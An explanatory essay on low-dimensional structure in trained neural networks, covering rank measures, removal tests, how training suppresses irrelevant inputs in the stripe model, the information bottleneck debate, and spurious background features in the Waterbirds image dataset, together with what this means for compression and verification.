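# Low-dimensional structure in trained neural networks and its use for compression and verification

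## What it means for a trained network to be low-dimensional

A neural network is a mathematical function whose many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, are learned from examples. Large language models have billions of parameters. A network has low-dimensional structure when something about it (its weights, its internal signals, its response to inputs) varies in far fewer independent ways than the number of parameters would allow. This structure matters for compression because the network might fit in less memory, and for verification because a small description is easier to check than a large one. It may also help explain why deep networks often need fewer examples than they have parameters. Balzano, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures*, suggest that part of the reason is that training itself tends to favour low-dimensional solutions.

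"Low-dimensional" covers several different properties, however, and a network can have one of them without the others.

### Layers, parameters and activations

The simplest deep network, the multilayer perceptron, alternates two operations. A layer first multiplies its input, a list of numbers, by a matrix of weights. It then applies a fixed nonlinear function to each number in the result. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. With three layers the whole network is

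f(x) = W₃ σ(W₂ σ(W₁ x))

where x is the input, the Ws are weight matrices and σ is the nonlinear function. Without σ the three matrices would multiply out into a single matrix, and depth would add nothing to what the network can compute. Transformers, the networks behind language models, add attention layers that pass information between positions in a text, but these too rest on weight matrices.

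Training usually starts from random weights. A loss function measures the error on the training examples, and an algorithm repeatedly shifts the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss, called the negative gradient.

A layer's activation is the vector of numbers it produces for one input. Activations change with every input, while weights stay fixed once training ends. A statement about the dimension of the weights may be false of the activations, and vice versa.

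### One matrix worked by hand

A layer with 64 units outputs a point in a 64-dimensional space. A subspace is a flat region of such a space that passes through the origin, such as a line or a plane, and its dimension is the number of independent directions in it. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its outputs.

The matrix W with rows (5, 4) and (4, 5) stretches the input (1, 1) ninefold, to (9, 9), and leaves (1, −1) unchanged. These two directions are at right angles, and every input is a combination of them. The singular value decomposition (SVD) of W lists these directions in order of how much W stretches them. The stretch factors, called singular values, are 9 and 1. Both are nonzero, so W has rank two.

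Dropping the weaker direction leaves a rank-one matrix whose four entries are all 4.5. Each entry is off by 0.5, so the squared errors add up to 1, the square of the dropped singular value. In general, keeping the r largest singular values gives the best possible rank-r approximation, and its squared error is the sum of the squares of the dropped singular values. Balzano and colleagues trace this theorem to Schmidt in 1907 and to Eckart and Young in 1936.

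Low rank saves space because two thin matrices can replace one large one. For a matrix of rank r with m rows and n columns, the thin pair holds r(m + n) numbers instead of mn. *LRCC* (2026), a compression method for transformers, gives the break-even rank for computation as mn/(m + n). A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix must therefore be reduced to a rank below 2,048 before the split saves anything. For the small matrix W, the break-even rank is one, so even its rank-one version saves nothing.

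Strict rank is a poor guide to real networks, since noise keeps almost every singular value slightly above zero. Researchers therefore use softer counts. The effective rank treats the singular values as shares of their total, q₁, q₂ and so on, and takes the exponential of the entropy of those shares:

effective rank = exp(−Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ)

*Effective Rank Analysis and Regularization for Enhanced 3D Gaussian Splatting* (2024) uses this form. The shares for W are 0.9 and 0.1, which gives 1.38. When K of the values are equal and the rest are zero, the formula returns exactly K, as *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) points out. The stable rank instead divides the sum of the squared singular values by the largest square, which for W gives 82/81, or 1.01. Other measures count the directions needed to reach a set share of that sum. The first direction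 of W holds 98.8% of it, so a 90% threshold requires one direction and a 99% threshold requires two.

These disagreements can be much larger. A matrix with one singular value of 10 and a hundred singular values of 1 has a stable rank of 2 and an effective rank of about 89. *ER-LoRA* (2025) states that the stable rank is never the larger of the two. *The low-rank hypothesis of complex systems* (2022) lists other measures, including an "elbow" rank that depends on where the plotted singular values bend. Saying that a layer has dimension 12 therefore means little without saying which measure was used.

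### Five claims under one name

At least five separate claims go by the name of low dimension, and each concerns a different object.

| Claim | What to measure |
|---|---|
| The data vary in few ways | Distances between neighbouring examples |
| The output responds to few input directions | Derivatives of the output with respect to the input |
| Activations occupy few directions | Singular values of the activations, collected over many inputs |
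| Weight matrices have low rank | Singular values of each weight matrix |
| Training changes the weights in few directions | Singular values of the final weights minus the starting weights |

The matrix W is enough to show how most of these differ. Suppose the inputs spread over the whole plane, and the network's output is the sum of the two numbers that W produces. That output is 9x₁ + 9x₂, so it doesn't change when an input moves along (1, −1). It depends only on the input's component along (1, 1), although the data, the activations and the weight matrix are all two-dimensional. Now suppose instead that every input is a multiple of (1, 1). The activations then fall on a single line, although W still has rank two. Finally, suppose that training started from the identity matrix, with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), and ended at W. The change has a 4 in every place and so has rank one, but the weights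 have full rank both before and after training. Balzano and colleagues likewise note that when engineers train low-rank adapters, which are small matrices, and add them to a frozen model, the sum is generally not low-rank.

Low-rank weights do not guarantee low-dimensional activations, because the nonlinearity can raise the rank. Sanyal, Kanade and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via Deep Low-Rank Representations*, give the example of a matrix with rows (1, −1, 1) and (−1, 1, −1). The second row is the negative of the first, so the rank is one. After ReLU the rows are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0), and the rank is two. In a larger test, they reduced the inputs to a nonlinearity to rank 100. The outputs had full rank, and their first 100 directions explained only 94% of the variance.

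In real networks, the evidence differs from claim to claim. For the data, the main complication is curvature. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers, but pictures of objects fill only a thin, curved surface in that 3,072-dimensional space. *Dimensionality compression and expansion in Deep Neural Networks* (Recanatesi, Advani and colleagues, 2019) compares this surface to a sheet of paper, which stays two-dimensional when rolled up. Methods that look for flat directions, including SVD, also count the extra dimensions the surface curves through, and on image sets they greatly overestimated the surface's own dimension. Neither count is wrong, and in The Transmitter's *Dimensionality—neuroscience's red herring?* (2026), the neuroscientist Matthew Perich warns against relying on a single interpretation of dimension in the study of brains, where the same measures are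 used. Recanatesi and colleagues call the surface's dimension "intrinsic dimensionality". In work on training, the term better fits a different quantity, the intrinsic dimension of a task, which is the smallest number of adjustable coordinates with which training reaches a set share, usually 90%, of full performance.

Activations are often low-dimensional, though not evenly through a network. Recanatesi and colleagues measured two trained image classifiers layer by layer and found that the early layers raised the dimension and the late ones lowered it. Sanyal and colleagues found an effective rank as low as ten just before the final layer of an ordinary image classifier, in a layer with at least 512 units. *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) reports that the vectors that feed the attention layers in a Llama language model with 70 billion parameters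 have low stable rank at every depth. This last result is limited by its measure, since one dominant direction can lower the stable rank by itself.

In some transformers, the layers' outputs are closer to low-dimensional than the weights are. *Compressing Transformers* (Yu and Wu, 2023) measured the fraction of directions needed to retain 90% of the energy, meaning the sum of squares, in an image transformer with twelve blocks. The layers' outputs needed a smaller fraction than the weight matrices, which were close to full rank. *Activation-Informed Pareto-Guided Low-Rank Compression for Efficient LLM/VLM* (2025) describes the same contrast in language models, where directly truncating the weights of some layers greatly reduces performance.

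Balzano and colleagues plot the singular values of the weight change during training in one late layer of four kinds of network, and in each only a small portion of them grows much. Sonthalia, Murray and Montúfar (2025) provide some theoretical support in *Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them*, showing that in two-layer networks the gradient for the input weights is approximately low-rank, with two rank-one terms dominating. Most of the theory, however, concerns deep linear networks, which omit the activation function σ, and nobody has yet extended all of it to ordinary networks.

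Low-dimensional activations can also appear in a network whose inner layers were never trained. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) describes transformers whose inner weights stayed at their random starting values while training adjusted only the embeddings, the vectors that represent the symbols. These networks still solved simple algorithmic tasks, using low-dimensional subspaces. On language modelling, their activations were concentrated in fewer directions than those of fully trained transformers and they performed worse, so using fewer directions can mean that a network has missed part of the task.

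### Removal tests

Counting the directions in which activations vary does not show which of them the network uses. The usual way to find out is to keep only the part of the activation that lies in a chosen subspace and run the later layers on it. If the network still performs the task well, the subspace is sufficient. A second test removes the subspace and keeps everything else, and the subspace is necessary if performance falls to chance.

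Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, applied both tests to small transformers that predict the next symbol in a random sequence with four states. The hidden layer had 64 dimensions. Schiffman chose the subspace by ranking directions on a combination of how much the activations vary along them and how strongly the output responds to them. With only the top three directions, the networks scored 74.8%, the same as with all 64. Without those three, they scored between 24% and 26%, where chance is 25%. Removing three random directions instead made no difference. The three directions along which the activations vary most are nearly the same as the top three and account for 89% of the variance, but accounting for 99.9% takes 43 to 46 directions. A count based on variance alone can therefore include some forty directions that the prediction does not need.

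The sufficient and necessary subspaces are the same size in this case, but they can differ. For example, suppose two units both detect an object. Each outputs 0 when the object is absent and +1 or −1 at random, independently of the other, when it is present. The next layer classifies the object as present if either output is nonzero. Keeping only one unit gives perfect accuracy, so one dimension is sufficient. Removing that unit instead doesn't reduce accuracy, because the other one still works. Removing the diagonal direction (1, 1) zeroes both outputs only when they agree, so accuracy falls to 75% if the object is present half the time. Reducing accuracy to chance requires removing both dimensions.

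Schiffman found this kind of redundancy in transformers that do addition with wrap-around, as on a clock face, after grokking (generalizing long after memorizing the training data). On average, 10 dimensions were enough, but 18 had to be removed to reduce accuracy to chance. Preserving an answer can also take more dimensions than must be removed to ruin it. In one task from *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (Zhang and Liu, 2026), the label is the product of two hidden signs, and either sign alone is uninformative. If a network stored each sign along its own direction, it would need both directions to answer correctly, so deleting either one would ruin the answer.

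The relevant dimension count depends on the purpose. Making a model smaller requires a sufficient subspace, while switching a behaviour off, or claiming that nothing else in the layer produces it, requires a necessary one.

Both counts depend on the order in which one tries the directions. When Schiffman shuffled the order for the addition networks, the averages rose from 10 and 18 to 44 and 49, so published counts are best read as upper limits on the dimension of the smallest possible subspace. A subspace can also pass both tests even if some of its dimensions don't matter or the deleted part held information about the task. Deletion may also produce activations unlike any that occur in normal use, and the later layers' response to those may not show how they normally work.

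### Irrelevant and spurious variables

If training condenses a task into a few directions, it must discard some information about the input, and it matters which information. An irrelevant variable is an input feature with no bearing on the correct answer. A spurious variable doesn't determine the answer either, but it predicts the answer in the training data, so it can mislead a network elsewhere. The standard example is a classifier that separates cows from camels. Cows are mostly photographed on grass and camels in deserts, so a network that has learned the background colour will label a cow on sand a camel. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) also recounts the case of a network for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays. It had learned to recognise the metal token that technicians place at the edge of the picture, whose position differs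 between hospitals.

Statisticians use "spurious" for any correlation that is not causal. Bell and Wang reviewed 65 machine-learning papers and found that very few relied on that definition. Researchers mostly judge a correlation by practical tests, such as whether it holds up on new data. A correlation can be spurious in the statistical sense and still be useful for prediction. For example, the height of the tide predicts how bright the night is because the moon affects both.

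Deleting a spurious or an irrelevant variable leaves the right answer unchanged, and *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?* (2024) builds on this similarity. But using a spurious variable lowers the training loss, while using an irrelevant one should not, at least with unlimited data.

With limited data, irrelevant inputs can appear relevant by chance, as a calculation by Zhang and Liu shows. They consider n examples with labels of +1 or −1, and d irrelevant inputs that are pure noise with variance one. The product of one noise input and the label averages to zero over infinitely many examples, but over n examples the square of that average is typically about 1/n. Summed over all d inputs, the expected total is d/n. This is 0.01 for 100 irrelevant inputs and 10,000 examples, but 100 for 10,000 irrelevant inputs and 100 examples, which leaves the network plenty of accidental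 patterns to memorize.

A small dimension is not evidence that a network is correct. For example, a classifier that identifies cows only by whether the background is green or yellow responds to a single direction, but it misclassifies every cow on a beach.

### Testing, statistical bounds and proof

Three kinds of assurance can support claims about a network's behaviour. The weakest is testing, in which one runs the network on sample inputs and counts the failures. This establishes how the network behaves on those inputs only.

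A statistical bound extends the result to untested inputs, but only probabilistically. If 3,000 independent test inputs produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. This guarantee doesn't hold when future inputs come from a different source than the test inputs, as in the example of the cow on the beach.

Formal verification mathematically proves that a network meets a specification, a property written down in advance, for every input in a given set. For the small network with output 9x₁ + 9x₂, a specification might require the output to stay between 0 and 18 whenever both inputs lie between 0 and 1. One line of arithmetic proves this for all of the infinitely many inputs in that set. The proof does not cover inputs outside the set, and it does not show that the specification is the right one. This limits verification for tasks like recognizing a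 cow, which nobody knows how to specify in full.

A small description could help with each of these. In testing, it could let us cover more of the possible inputs. If the output depends on two inputs, a grid with ten values for each has 100 points, and we can test them all. With a hundred inputs, a grid with ten values for each has 10¹⁰⁰ points, which is too many to test.

For statistical bounds, the gain comes from a standard result of learning theory. Suppose that a network has a description of k bits, in a code fixed before anyone looks at the data, and that training used n independent examples. Then with probability at least 1 − δ,

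true error ≤ training error + √((k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

With 100,000 examples, a δ of 0.05 and a description of 1,000 bits, the last term is about 0.06. With a million bits it is about 1.9, and the bound is useless because no error rate can exceed 1. This bound gives a useful guarantee for a network with billions of parameters only if the network has a far shorter description.

Low-dimensional structure helps verification by reducing the number of cases a proof must cover. Each ReLU unit either passes its input on or outputs zero. If a verifier cannot determine in advance which will happen at 20 of the units, there are about a million possible combinations, and with 300 there are more than 10⁹⁰. Branch-and-bound verifiers split a problem into such cases and try to rule out most of them in groups, which is far more feasible when few units or few inputs are involved.

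A proof about the compressed network carries over to the original only with a bound on how far their outputs can differ. Tests on sample inputs can miss this difference. Suppose we replace W with its rank-one version, the matrix of 4.5s, and test the replacement only on multiples of (1, 1). The two matrices agree on every test, but on the input (1, −1), W returns (1, −1) and the replacement returns (0, 0). For a single matrix, the SVD guarantees that the error is at most the largest discarded singular value times the length of the input. Useful bounds are much harder to get for many layers with nonlinearities between them. Removal tests do not provide them either, because they also run on samples.

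Three questions remain about any trained network. Does ordinary training discard irrelevant variables and condense the task into a few directions, or does someone have to force it to? Where training does this, does the model need less storage and compute, after accounting for lost accuracy? And does the smaller description let us prove, or at least bound, something about the network that we could not prove or bound before?

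## A network trained on inputs that do not affect the answer

The simplest way to find out whether ordinary training discards irrelevant variables is to deliberately include some in the training data. Paccolat, Petrini and colleagues did this in *Geometric compression of invariant manifolds in neural nets* (2021), using an artificial task in which one input determines the label and all the others are noise. Because they knew which inputs were irrelevant, they could use the weights to measure how strongly the trained network still responded to them.

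### The stripe model

Each example is a point in d dimensions whose coordinates are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance one. Only the first coordinate, x₁, affects the label. The label is −1 if x₁ lies between −0.3 and about 1.19, and +1 otherwise, which makes the two labels equally common. In two dimensions, the negative points fill a vertical stripe. No single straight cut separates the labels, so the network must be nonlinear to classify the points correctly.

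The network has one hidden layer of 10,000 ReLU units, or neurons. Each neuron computes

a · σ(w · x + b)

where w is its list of input weights, b is an offset and a is its output weight. The prediction is the average over all neurons. Training uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y × prediction), where y is the label. This loss is zero once the prediction has the right sign and a size of at least 1, so examples that the network has fitted stop influencing the weights. Paccolat and colleagues used plain gradient descent, with no added penalty that would favour small or simple weights. They also multiplied the output by a very small number, 10⁻⁶, which has much the same effect as starting from tiny weights. The weights then have to grow a great deal before the predictions reach 1.

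### Why neurons turn toward the informative direction

At first all predictions are near zero and every example pulls on the weights equally. Each neuron then evolves independently of the others. Gradient descent changes its input weights in proportion to

a × (average of y · x over the training set, counting only examples that activate the neuron)

Along x₁ this average is generally not zero, because the label depends on x₁. For example, if a neuron is active only where x₁ exceeds 1, most of the points it responds to have the label +1, and the average of y · x₁ is about 0.15. Along an irrelevant coordinate, positive and negative values are equally common whatever the label, so with unlimited data the average for this neuron is exactly zero.

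However, neurons start out pointing in random directions, and a tilted neuron is active more often on one side of an irrelevant coordinate than on the other. This also gives the irrelevant weights a systematic push. In the stripe model, the push is too weak to keep up with the growth along x₁, and it fades as the neuron turns. The growth along x₁ is exponential because the input weights and the output weight a each grow faster as the other gets larger. The random starting weights on the irrelevant coordinates soon become negligible by comparison. In a two-dimensional run with 10,000 examples, the neurons moved toward three points on the informative axis, as the theory predicted, except for a few that never moved because no training example activated them.

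With unlimited data, a neuron would keep turning indefinitely. With p examples, the average along an irrelevant coordinate is a random number of order 1/√p, for the same reason that irrelevant inputs correlate with labels by chance in Zhang and Liu's calculation. For the neuron that is active above x₁ = 1, this average is typically about 0.004 when p is 10,000, roughly a fortieth of the push along x₁. The push along the irrelevant coordinates doesn't fade as the neuron turns. Once it dominates, the irrelevant weights grow at the same exponential rate as the informative one but are smaller by a factor of order √p, and the neuron stops turning.

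### Suppressed but not erased

Paccolat and colleagues define the amplification factor of the whole network as the root-mean-square weight on the informative input, x₁, divided by the root-mean-square weight on an irrelevant coordinate, so it starts at 1. They measured it in 5 and 10 dimensions for a range of training-set sizes p, with 20 repetitions. It grew as √p, so suppressing the irrelevant inputs twice as strongly takes four times as much data.

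Most of the suppression happens before the network has fitted a tenth of the examples. As fitting proceeds, examples far from the edges of the stripe stop contributing to the loss first, and the amplification factor stays at the same order of magnitude. At the end, only a few examples still affect the weights. The theory doesn't cover that stage, but it made little difference in the simulations. The scale of the starting weights matters because suppression takes time proportional to log p and must finish before the predictions reach 1. Larger training sets therefore need smaller starting weights for full suppression.

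The first layer is only approximately low-rank. If the amplification factor is 100, each irrelevant direction holds one ten-thousandth as much squared weight as the informative one. In a ten-dimensional problem, one dimension is then enough to capture 90% of the layer's squared weight, but the layer's strict rank is still ten. An engineer could delete the small weights, which gradient descent leaves in place.

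The difference also matters for verification, because the claim that this network's output ignores x₂ is false and so can't be proved. Moving an input 100 units along an irrelevant direction can affect a neuron about as much as moving it one unit along x₁. A proof would need to limit the range of the irrelevant inputs and then bound their total effect. The same mechanism also wouldn't suppress a spurious variable, because the variable's average product with the label isn't zero.

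### Lazy training

Suppression of the irrelevant inputs depends on the weights having to move substantially. When Paccolat and colleagues multiplied the network's output by a large number, tiny changes to many weights were enough to fit the data. Geiger, Petrini and Wyart (2020) explain in *A Phase Diagram for Deep Learning* that such changes add up in the output but barely affect how the output responds to each weight. This regime is called lazy training. In the other regime, feature learning, the neurons' weight vectors change direction and the internal representation changes. The crossover between the two regimes is smooth.

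A lazy network is equivalent to a kernel method, which predicts the label of a new point from the labels of training points, weighted by a fixed measure of similarity. For a lazy network, this measure is the neural tangent kernel, which rates two inputs as similar if small changes in the weights would affect the network's output at both in similar ways. With random starting weights, the kernel gives all input directions equal weight, so two points with the same x₁ count as dissimilar if their irrelevant coordinates differ.

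Predicting from nearby examples takes a lot of data in many dimensions, because nearly all points are far apart. In d dimensions, the distance from a point to its nearest neighbour among p examples shrinks only as p^(−1/d). In ten dimensions, ten times as much data brings the nearest neighbour only about 21% closer. Suppressing the irrelevant coordinates moves points with similar x₁ closer together without any new data.

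### How much data the suppression saves

The test error in these experiments falls as a power of the training-set size, p^(−β), and a larger exponent β means faster learning. For lazy training on the stripe model, earlier theory on kernels gives

β = d / (3d − 2)

The same theory shows that shrinking the irrelevant coordinates by a factor Λ before training divides the error by a further Λ^(2(d−1)/(3d−2)). Feature learning shrinks them by about √p. Substituting √p for Λ adds (d − 1)/(3d − 2) to the exponent, which gives

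β = (2d − 1) / (3d − 2)

For d = 10, the exponents are 10/28 for lazy training and 19/28 for feature learning. Ten times as much data cuts the error about 2.3-fold in lazy training and 4.8-fold in feature learning. Cutting the error tenfold takes about 630 times as much data in lazy training and about 30 times as much in feature learning.

This derivation assumes that feature learning helps mainly by suppressing the irrelevant coordinates. Paccolat and colleagues tested the assumption by shrinking those coordinates by the amplification factor they had measured, then using lazy training on the altered data. The error closely matched that of feature learning, which is good evidence that suppression causes the improvement, at least in this task.

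Another experiment used a three-dimensional cylinder model, where the label depends on the distance from an axis, so two directions matter and one does not. The amplification factor again grew as √p. The predicted gain is smaller because there is only one irrelevant direction to suppress, and the measured errors were consistent with both predictions.

| Task | Irrelevant directions | β, lazy | β, feature learning | Error reduction from ten times the data (lazy / feature) |
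|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripe, d = 5 | 4 | 0.38 | 0.69 | 2.4 / 4.9 |
| Stripe, d = 10 | 9 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 2.3 / 4.8 |
| Cylinder, d = 3 | 1 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 2.7 / 3.2 |

### Handwritten digits

To see whether something similar happens with real data, Paccolat and colleagues trained a 16-layer convolutional network to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, using images from the MNIST dataset. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in an image. The learning exponent was about 0.5 in feature learning, so ten times as much data cut the error about 3.2-fold. For the kernel of the untrained network, the exponent was about 0.3, and the same increase in data cut the error about 2-fold.

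The amplification factor could not be measured for digit images because nobody knows in advance which directions in them are irrelevant, so the comparison uses the tangent kernel instead. Before training, none of the kernel's ten strongest components matched the labels closely. After training, the first component accounted for most of the match with the labels, and the second for a sizeable share. The stripe model showed the same shift. In both tasks, a kernel method using the trained network's kernel did about as well as the network.

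These parallels make suppression a plausible account of what the digit classifier learned, but other kinds of feature learning could also align the kernel with the labels. The dimension of the last hidden layer's activations is also uncertain. They fell close to a single curve when plotted along two axes, but an estimate based on distances between neighbouring points gave about six dimensions.

The irrelevant variation in images mostly follows curved paths in pixel space, not flat directions. Shifting or slightly bending a digit, for example, moves the image along such a path without changing which digit it shows. Petrini (2023), in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks*, found that fully connected networks, in which every neuron receives every input, learn to ignore irrelevant flat directions but can do poorly with rotations and smooth deformations. They may then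 overfit, and a kernel method can be the better choice. Convolutional networks handle deformations much better. How well the stripe model's lesson transfers therefore depends on whether the architecture suits the kind of irrelevant variation in the data.

### The information bottleneck dispute

A similar claim appeared a few years earlier in the information bottleneck theory of deep learning. According to this theory, a good internal representation keeps the information about the label and as little other information about the input as possible. Information here means mutual information, which is the average number of bits that knowing one variable reveals about another.

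Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, tested this on small networks with 12 binary inputs, which allow 4,096 patterns, or 12 bits. Because of a symmetry in the task, the label depended only on which of 64 groups a pattern belonged to, so a layer needed to keep at most 6 of the 12 bits. The networks used tanh, an S-shaped activation function that flattens out at −1 and +1. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby sorted each neuron's output into 30 equal bins to estimate the information. They reported a short fitting phase, in which the layers gained information about the label, then a much longer compression phase, in which the layers lost information about the input. They attributed the compression to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which uses a different random subset of the examples at each step, and thought the compression was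 largely responsible for the networks' success on new data.

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, objected that the mutual information between input and activation is ill-defined for deterministic networks. With continuous inputs it is generally infinite, because the same input always produces the same activation. The estimates are finite only because the activations are sorted into bins. As the weights of a tanh network grow, its outputs move towards −1 or +1 and end up in the two outermost bins, so the estimate falls towards one bit per neuron. ReLU outputs have no upper limit, and ReLU networks showed no compression phase, though they still generalized. Tanh networks also compressed when every training step used the whole training set, so random sampling did not cause the compression.

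Better estimates did not support the general claim of compression. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) uses quantized networks, whose activations take a limited set of values, to avoid infinite information values. It finds a fitting phase but no compression in ReLU hidden layers. In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) added noise inside the network to make the information finite. They concluded that the earlier experiments had been tracking a geometric effect, the clustering of examples from the same class. An extreme form of this clustering is called neural collapse.

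A narrower version of the claim holds. When Saxe and colleagues gave networks separate relevant and irrelevant inputs, information about the irrelevant ones fell, even where total information about the input rose. It fell during fitting rather than in a later phase, which fits the stripe model, where suppression comes early. According to *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), Gabrié and colleagues also found compression in ReLU networks when the task contained irrelevant information. But the amplification factor cannot be determined from mutual information alone, because if a network multiplies an input by 0.01, multiplying by 100 recovers it and no information is lost.

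*Learning to Compress* (Patel and Shwartz Ziv, 2024) avoids this problem with a geometric measure, the local rank of a layer. This is the number of independent input directions to which the layer responds appreciably near a given example, averaged over examples. A response counts as appreciable if the corresponding singular value exceeds a chosen threshold. The local rank fell late in training in every layer of two small networks, one trained on artificial data and one on MNIST. The paper links this to the old compression phase. However, a falling local rank shows only that responses have dropped below the threshold.

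### Several relevant directions

In the stripe model, the label depends on one direction, which is an input coordinate. In a multi-index model, the label depends on r directions in the d-dimensional input space, and these can point anywhere. *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2025) proves that a two-layer network can learn a broad class of these models from a number of examples roughly proportional to d. No method can learn them from fewer examples, except by a factor that grows more slowly than any power of d.

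Their proof shows that early in training, each gradient step multiplies a neuron's weights by nearly the same matrix. This matrix scales the relevant directions by fixed factors and the rest by about √(d/n), because of sampling noise. For example, if d is 10,000 and n is a million, the irrelevant directions have a factor of about 0.1, and two relevant directions might have factors of 1 and 0.8. A random neuron starts with about 100 times as much weight in the irrelevant directions together as in either relevant one. After four steps, the weaker relevant direction outweighs the noise about 40 to 1. But after 50 steps, the stronger relevant direction outweighs the weaker by about 70,000 to 1, and the network has in effect lost the weaker one. The first layer must therefore train long enough to suppress the noise but stop before it loses the weaker direction.

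Sampling noise also tilts the directions that the network finds. The total error is about √(d/n), or 1/√n for each irrelevant direction, which matches the √p suppression in the stripe model. The theorem requires Gaussian inputs and two layers that are trained separately. It also excludes tasks in which the network can detect some directions only after learning others. In a small experiment that trained both layers together, the number of examples needed came closer to scaling linearly with d as d grew.

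Much of the recent work finds relevant directions from the average gradient outer product. For each example, the gradient of the output with respect to the input is multiplied by its own transpose to form a d by d matrix, and these matrices are averaged over the data. *K-Inverse-RFM* (2026) explains that each diagonal entry is the average squared slope for one input. In the earlier example with output 9x₁ + 9x₂, the gradient is (9, 9) everywhere, so every entry of the matrix is 81. The matrix has rank one, and its one relevant direction is (1, 1).

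By this measure, even lazy training gathers some information about which directions matter. Zhu, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace*, fitted a kernel method with a fixed kernel and computed the matrix from its predictions. They prove that when a simple part of the target involves every relevant direction, the strongest directions of the matrix can match the relevant subspace while the predictions are still poor. For a fourth-degree target whose linear part reveals the direction, accurate prediction takes on the order of d⁴ examples, but finding the direction takes only slightly more than d.

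A fixed kernel cannot use this knowledge, but a recursive feature machine can, by rescaling the inputs with the matrix and fitting again. Zhu and colleagues show that the first rescaling enlarges the relevant directions and leaves the others almost unchanged, so the irrelevant directions become smaller relative to the relevant ones, as in the stripe model. In their experiments with 100 inputs, further rounds improved both the directions and the predictions.

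The matrix describes the response of the whole network, however, and not its internal structure. Consider four ReLU neurons that together compute

σ(x₁ + x₂) − σ(−x₁ − x₂) + σ(x₁ − x₂) − σ(−x₁ + x₂)

The first pair of neurons gives x₁ + x₂ and the second gives x₁ − x₂, so the output is exactly 2x₁. The gradient matrix has rank one and shows no dependence on x₂, although every neuron responds to x₂ as strongly as to x₁. *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (2026) makes the same point about networks trained close to a target that depends on only one direction. Their gradient matrix is nearly rank one, but every network that fits the target exactly has the same matrix, whether or not its neurons align with that direction, so one has to examine the neurons to tell these networks apart. The difference matters when shrinking a network, because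 deleting one of the four neurons in this example would make the output depend on x₂.

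## Image classifiers trained with misleading backgrounds

A spurious variable predicts the training labels, so gradient descent trains the network to use it instead of suppressing it like an irrelevant input. Theory alone doesn't show whether the network also learns the variable that determines the label. The standard test case is a set of bird pictures.

### The Waterbirds dataset

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and mallards, from landbirds. In the training set, about 95% of the waterbirds appear in front of an ocean or lake, and about 95% of the landbirds in front of a forest. The 4,795 training images fall into four groups:

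| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds.

Sagawa and colleagues started from ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network already trained to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large general collection. After ordinary training on Waterbirds, it classified every training image correctly. On test images its average accuracy was 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy, the lowest of the four group accuracies, was only 60.0%. The average can be high despite this because it weights each group by its share of the training set, and waterbirds on land make up just 1.2% of that set, so a network that got all of them wrong could still average 98.8%.

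The gap between 100% training accuracy and 60% test accuracy suggests that the network partly memorized the exceptions. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training early, worst-group accuracy was 7.1% on the training images and 6.7% on the test images, while average test accuracy was 93.8%. The network was then classifying the worst group almost entirely by background. Minimizing the worst group's loss instead of the average loss, again with early stopping, raised worst-group test accuracy to 86.0%, but this method requires recording the background of every training image.

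### Retraining only the last layer

The ordinary network might fail on the exceptions because it has no usable representation of the bird, or because it has one and the background outweighs it. To distinguish these explanations, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, replaced the last layer and trained only the new one, using validation images in which all four groups were equally common. The full validation set has 1,199 images, according to *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023). Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, slightly above the 91.4% they list for training on the worst group's loss.

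The last layer takes a weighted sum of the activations it receives. Suppose one activation, b, is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and another, g, is +1 for water and −1 for land. A last layer that computes b + 2g is right when bird and background agree and wrong when they don't, while a new last layer that computes b alone is always right. If the activations held no information about the bird, a waterbird and a landbird in the same forest would produce the same activations, and no choice of weights could separate them. The earlier layers were frozen when the last layer was retrained, so the activations already held this information. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the real network's output for a picture is, as in this example, approximately the sum of its outputs for the bird and for the background.

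Retraining lowered average accuracy, weighted by the training mix, from 98.1% to 94.2%, because the background helps predict the label in that mix.

In another experiment, they varied how often the background matched the bird during training, then tested the networks on birds against plain grey.

| Background matches bird in training | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary test images | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
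|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94% |

Even the network trained without any exceptions recognized birds well once the misleading background was removed. A network trained only on grey backgrounds did barely better, at 95.5%.

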